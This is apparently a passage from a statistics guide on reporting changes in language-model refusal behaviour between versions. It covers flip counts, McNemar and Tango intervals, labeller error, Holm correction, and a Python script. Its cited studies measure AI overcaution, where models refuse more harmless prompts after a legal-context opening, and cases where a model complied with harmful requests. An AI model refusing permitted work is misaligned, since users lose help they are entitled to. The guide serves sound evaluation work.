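> The old and new versions each refused 14 of the same 40 prompts. Both refused 9 and both answered 21. Five prompts changed from refused to answered and five from answered to refused, each 12.5% of the prompts (95% Wilson interval 5.5% to 26.1%). The net change was 0 points (95% Tango interval −16.6 to +16.6; McNemar mid-p = 0.88). Two runs of the old version differed on 11 prompts and two runs of the new version on 9, so reruns alone could produce the 10 flips between versions. The excess flip rate was −1.3 points (95% Wald interval −10.1 to +7.6; four-run test, p = 0.74). We found no evidence that the update changed the model's answers, but with 40 prompts we cannot rule out a few real changes or a moderate net change.

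If the control shows real reversals, the counts stay the same and the conclusion changes:

> The old and new versions each refused 14 of the same 40 prompts. Both refused 9 and both answered 21. Five prompts went from refused to answered and five from answered to refused (12.5% each; 95% Wilson interval 5.5% to 26.1%). The net change in refusal rate was 0 points (95% Tango interval −16.6 to +16.6; McNemar mid-p = 0.88). Two runs of the old version differed on 1 prompt, as did two runs of the new version. The excess flip rate was 22.5 points (95% Wald interval 9.6 to 35.4; four-run test, p = 0.00005). The model's answers changed in both directions, with no detectable net change. All five newly answered prompts were harmful and all five newly refused prompts were harmless (comparison planned in advance; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008).

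Both paragraphs use the mid-p test with Tango's interval because the two rarely contradict each other when there are so few flips.

### What to report, and why

The paragraph needs a short description of the methods beside it.

| Item | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts, their source, any shared templates, and whether anyone used a model's answers to choose them | Related prompts carry less information, and choosing prompts by their first answer creates a false shift |
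| Exact model names, dates of access, system prompt, temperature and other decoding settings | Providers can change a model without renaming it, and noise depends on the settings |
| Runs per prompt and the order of the runs | Readers can tell 200 prompts from 40 prompts run five times |
| Labelling method and its error rate | Labelling errors create false flips |
| Missing, blocked and unclear responses, for each version | The rule for handling them can create or hide a change |
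| All four cells of the table | Readers can recalculate the rates, intervals and tests |
| Interval method and level; test, one-sided or two-sided, and when the evaluator chose them | Different methods can lead to different conclusions from the same counts |
| The prompts that flipped, or a count by category | Whether a change is good depends on which requests it affects |

Some recent papers already print the flip counts. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that accept images, gives b and c in every results table so that readers can recompute each exact p-value. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from a passage, does the same. For one model, 22 of 902 items flipped one way and 5 the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.002. The other two cells are also worth printing, because some intervals for the net change, including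 Newcombe's, depend on them.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a labelling model's errors with two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. For refusals, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the labeller recognises, and specificity is the share of real answers that it leaves unflagged. To estimate both, a person labels a sample of the same responses. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 97% for both versions, a true rise of 10 percentage points in refusals will look like a rise of 8.7, because the errors multiply the net change by 0.90 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.87. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each version would show whether the update also changed the labeller's error rates.

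*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) reports most of the items in the table. Dahir gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, so the two conditions are languages rather than versions. A labelling model classified the 800 responses except for 34 that it declined to process, which Dahir labelled by hand and marked as hand-labelled. Dahir also checked 74 of the model's labels and found no errors, which still leaves a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 4.9% on the error rate. Dahir points out that the person who checked the labels had also translated the prompts, and that most of the sampled responses were easy to classify.

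Dahir's third label, "unclear", is essential to understanding the results. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English and 7 of them in Somali, a 93–0 split. It complied with 12 of the other Somali requests, and its remaining 81 responses were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. If refusal and compliance were the only labels, the model would appear to have complied with all 93.

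Papers handle unreadable responses in different ways. *MisleadQA* (2026) counts them as invalid and keeps them in every denominator, so a model can't improve its score by producing unreadable text. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives them random labels. Random labels are a bad idea in a paired comparison because each one has an even chance of creating a flip, so four unreadable responses on different prompts would add two random flips on average. It is safer to build the table twice, counting all unreadable responses first as refusals and then as compliance, and to report both results.

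Publishing the flipped prompts lets readers judge the change themselves, but some prompts and answers are too dangerous to release. Dahir publishes counts by category and keeps the responses private. An evaluator could also release a file listing each prompt's code number, category and labels from every run. Other people could then recalculate all the results without seeing any harmful text.

### A script for the calculations

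This Python script calculates the figures for the first pair of runs:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.optimize import brentq
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest

a, b, c, d = 9, 5, 5, 21   # b: refused, then complied
n = a + b + c + d          # c: complied, then refused

def mcnemar(b, c):
    """Two-sided exact and mid-p values."""
    if b + c == 0:
        return 1.0, 1.0
    exact = binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5).pvalue
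    point = binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)
    return exact, (1 - point / 2 if b == c else exact - point)

def tango(b, c, n, z=1.96):
    """95% limits for the net change, (c - b) / n."""
    def score(x):
        k = (2 * n - c + b) * x - b - c
        q = (sqrt(k * k + 8 * n * b * x * (1 - x)) - k) / (4 * n)
        return (c - b - n * x) / sqrt(n * (2 * q + x * (1 - x)))
    return [brentq(lambda x: score(x) - t, -0.999, 0.999)
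            for t in (z, -z)]

for name, count in [("All flips", b + c),
                    ("Refused, then complied", b),
                    ("Complied, then refused", c)]:
    result = binomtest(count, n)
    e = result.proportion_ci(method="exact")
    w = result.proportion_ci(method="wilson")
    print(f"{name}: {count}/{n}, exact {e.low:.1%} to {e.high:.1%}, "
          f"Wilson {w.low:.1%} to {w.high:.1%}")

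low, high = tango(b, c, n)
exact, midp = mcnemar(b, c)
print(f"Net change: {(c - b) / n:+.1%}, Tango {low:+.1%} to {high:+.1%}")
print(f"McNemar: exact p = {exact:.3f}, mid-p = {midp:.3f}")
```

The output is:

```
All flips: 10/40, exact 12.7% to 41.2%, Wilson 14.2% to 40.2%
Refused, then complied: 5/40, exact 4.2% to 26.8%, Wilson 5.5% to 26.1%
Complied, then refused: 5/40, exact 4.2% to 26.8%, Wilson 5.5% to 26.1%
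Net change: +0.0%, Tango -16.6% to +16.6%
McNemar: exact p = 1.000, mid-p = 0.877
```

SciPy's *binomtest* is two-sided by default, and choosing a one-sided test also makes the interval one-sided. In the documentation's example, 3 successes in 15 trials with the option "greater" give an interval from 5.7% to 100%. According to SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* page, the default interval is Clopper–Pearson, and "wilsoncc" is Wilson's interval with a continuity correction.

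The `mcnemar` function in the Python package statsmodels runs the exact test by default and has no mid-p option. Setting `exact=False` gives the asymptotic test, with a continuity correction unless the user also sets `correction=False`. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the corrected version.

### Several models, prefixes or categories

Evaluators often compare several models or prompt wordings in one study. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 64%.

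Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. P-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three remain significant. The Bonferroni correction would triple each p-value and leave only the first significant. In Python, `multipletests` in statsmodels applies Holm's method only if the user sets `method='holm'`, because the default is a variant called Holm–Sidak.

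The evaluator has to decide in advance which tests to correct together. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares prompts on sets of 18 to 20 problems. For each comparison, it reports the flips in both directions, a paired interval, the raw p-value, and Holm-corrected values for all 40 tests and for the 28 planned ones. Under one prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed problems instead of 15, with four flips one way and one the other. The raw p-value is 0.38 and both corrected values are 1. Comparisons on so few problems are rarely significant after such a correction. With either 28 or 40 tests, the smallest p-value can be significant only if at least 11 of the 20 answers flip, and 11 are enough only if all flip in the same direction.

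Planning fewer tests avoids some of this loss. *FutureBench* names one comparison as its primary test and labels the others exploratory, without correcting them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which measures refusals under five cues, uses Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's test that compares all five at once. The paper applies Holm's correction separately to harmful and harmless prompts, with 24 tests in each group.

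In a larger example, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". They ran each model at temperature zero and identified refusals with a labelling model and a list of typical refusal phrases. They pooled the five prompt categories, so they had 20 exact McNemar tests instead of 100, one for each combination of model, language and opening. They then applied Holm's correction to these tests.

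Claiming to be a lawyer generally made the models refuse more. In English, the defence lawyer opening raised the refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, from 5.6% to 14.3%. An opening that mentioned a national supreme court raised Gemma 4's rate from 10.7% to 21.8%. Both increases are far too large to be chance results from running 20 tests. The evidence for Qwen 3 is much weaker. The defence lawyer opening raised its refusal rate from 2.2% to 3.8%, with a corrected p-value of 0.045. Kucherenko and colleagues mark this increase as significant in their full table but call it non-significant in the main text.

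The paper prints only refusal rates and corrected p-values, but its code release includes the flip counts b and c for every comparison. Its one-sided tests looked only for increases in refusals. On English paragraphs from Swiss court judgments, Gemma's refusals fell from 0.5% to 0.1% of 1,652 paragraphs, a drop of six to eight refusals. The published p-value for this comparison is 1, but if no paragraph flipped the other way, a two-sided test of this comparison alone would give about 0.03 or less.

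The tests treat those 1,652 paragraphs as independent, but they came from only 200 judgments. For Llama 3.1 on German paragraphs, where refusals rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, the corrected p-value is 0.018. With about eight paragraphs per judgment, an intra-cluster correlation of just 0.05 would raise it to nearly 0.06. The much larger rise on English paragraphs, from 18.8% to 69.0%, doesn't depend on this assumption.

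### Categories invented after the fact

In the second model paragraph, the evaluator had sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless before running them. Suppose instead that all ten flips were noise, and the evaluator looked for something the five newly answered prompts had in common and found that all five mention a household object, while none of the newly refused prompts do. Comparing flips with and without household objects gives the same Fisher p-value of 0.008, but here it is meaningless, because someone who keeps looking will probably find a feature that separates any two groups of five prompts.

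Holm's correction can't fix this, because nobody knows how many features the evaluator considered and dropped. The evaluator can report the pattern as an idea for later study, or test it on new prompts written with and without household objects. Dahir treats all the results by category as exploratory, since each category has only 10 to 20 prompts.

A plan written in advance can still leave open choices that affect the result. Singh registered a two-point margin for the audit of equivalence claims, except where a claim stated its own. An early analysis treated each source's largest reported difference as its stated margin, which raised the number of claims with too few test items from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because no source had declared a margin, and published an account of the correction.

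### Singh's five-line standard

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should:

1. declare an equivalence margin;
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. report the flip rate beside the net change;
4. compare the sample size with the number the margin requires;
5. release the results for every item.

Singh applies these lines to the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on school maths problems. The usual report would give only the two scores. The longer one adds a two-point margin, the flip rate and the number of test items, which was 1,000 when Singh's formula requires 2,730 (about 3,780 with the correction for two margins). The second line is incomplete because Singh gives a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 points but not the result of the equivalence test, which would need a 90% interval.

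For the 40-prompt example with a 10-point margin, the five lines would show a failed equivalence test, a flip rate of 25% beside a net change of zero, and a sample of 40 prompts when 215 were required. This is much better than reporting that "refusals were unchanged". Readers can also use the flip rate and net change to work out b and c, the numbers of prompts that flipped in each direction.

However, Singh designed the standard for benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong by a fixed rule, and reports on small refusal studies need to include more. The five lines don't include a repeat-run control, so the two constructed data sets in this section would produce identical reports. They also omit the labelling error rate, the number of unclear responses and an interval around the flip rate. Singh's tables of required sample sizes don't cover refusal tests, so evaluators have to estimate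 the flip rate from a pilot. Releasing every output may also be unsafe when the prompts are harmful.

### Which claims the results support

The wording of the conclusion should depend on both the totals and the control. These examples all use 40 prompts:

| Result | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Level total, few flips (1 each way) | "We saw 2 flips; the true flip rate could be as high as 16.5%" | "The model behaves identically" |
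| Level total, flips no more frequent than in reruns (5 each way) | "We found no change beyond run-to-run noise" | "The update changed a quarter of the answers", or "The update changed nothing" |
| Level total, excess flips (5 each way) | "Answers changed in both directions, with no detectable net change" | "Refusal behaviour was unaffected" |
| Shifted total (2 towards compliance, 12 towards refusal) | "Refusals rose by 25 points (95% Tango interval 7.6 to 41.9)" | "The model only became stricter" |

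In the second row, the evaluator should state how much real change the data cannot rule out. For the noisy model, the upper limit on the excess flip rate is 7.6 points, or about three stable reversals among the 40 prompts.

Excess flips alone don't show that answers changed in both directions, because real changes in one direction could balance noise in the other. To check, the evaluator can look at the prompts where both old runs gave one label and both new runs gave the other. The constructed reversals include nine such prompts, five that changed towards compliance and four towards refusal, so the claim in the third row is justified.

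When the total shifts significantly, run-to-run noise is an unlikely explanation, but a new provider filter or a labeller that misreads the new version's style could still have produced the shift. The write-up should also mention the two flips towards compliance. They may be noise, but if both were on harmful requests that the old model reliably refused, they could matter more than the 12 new refusals.
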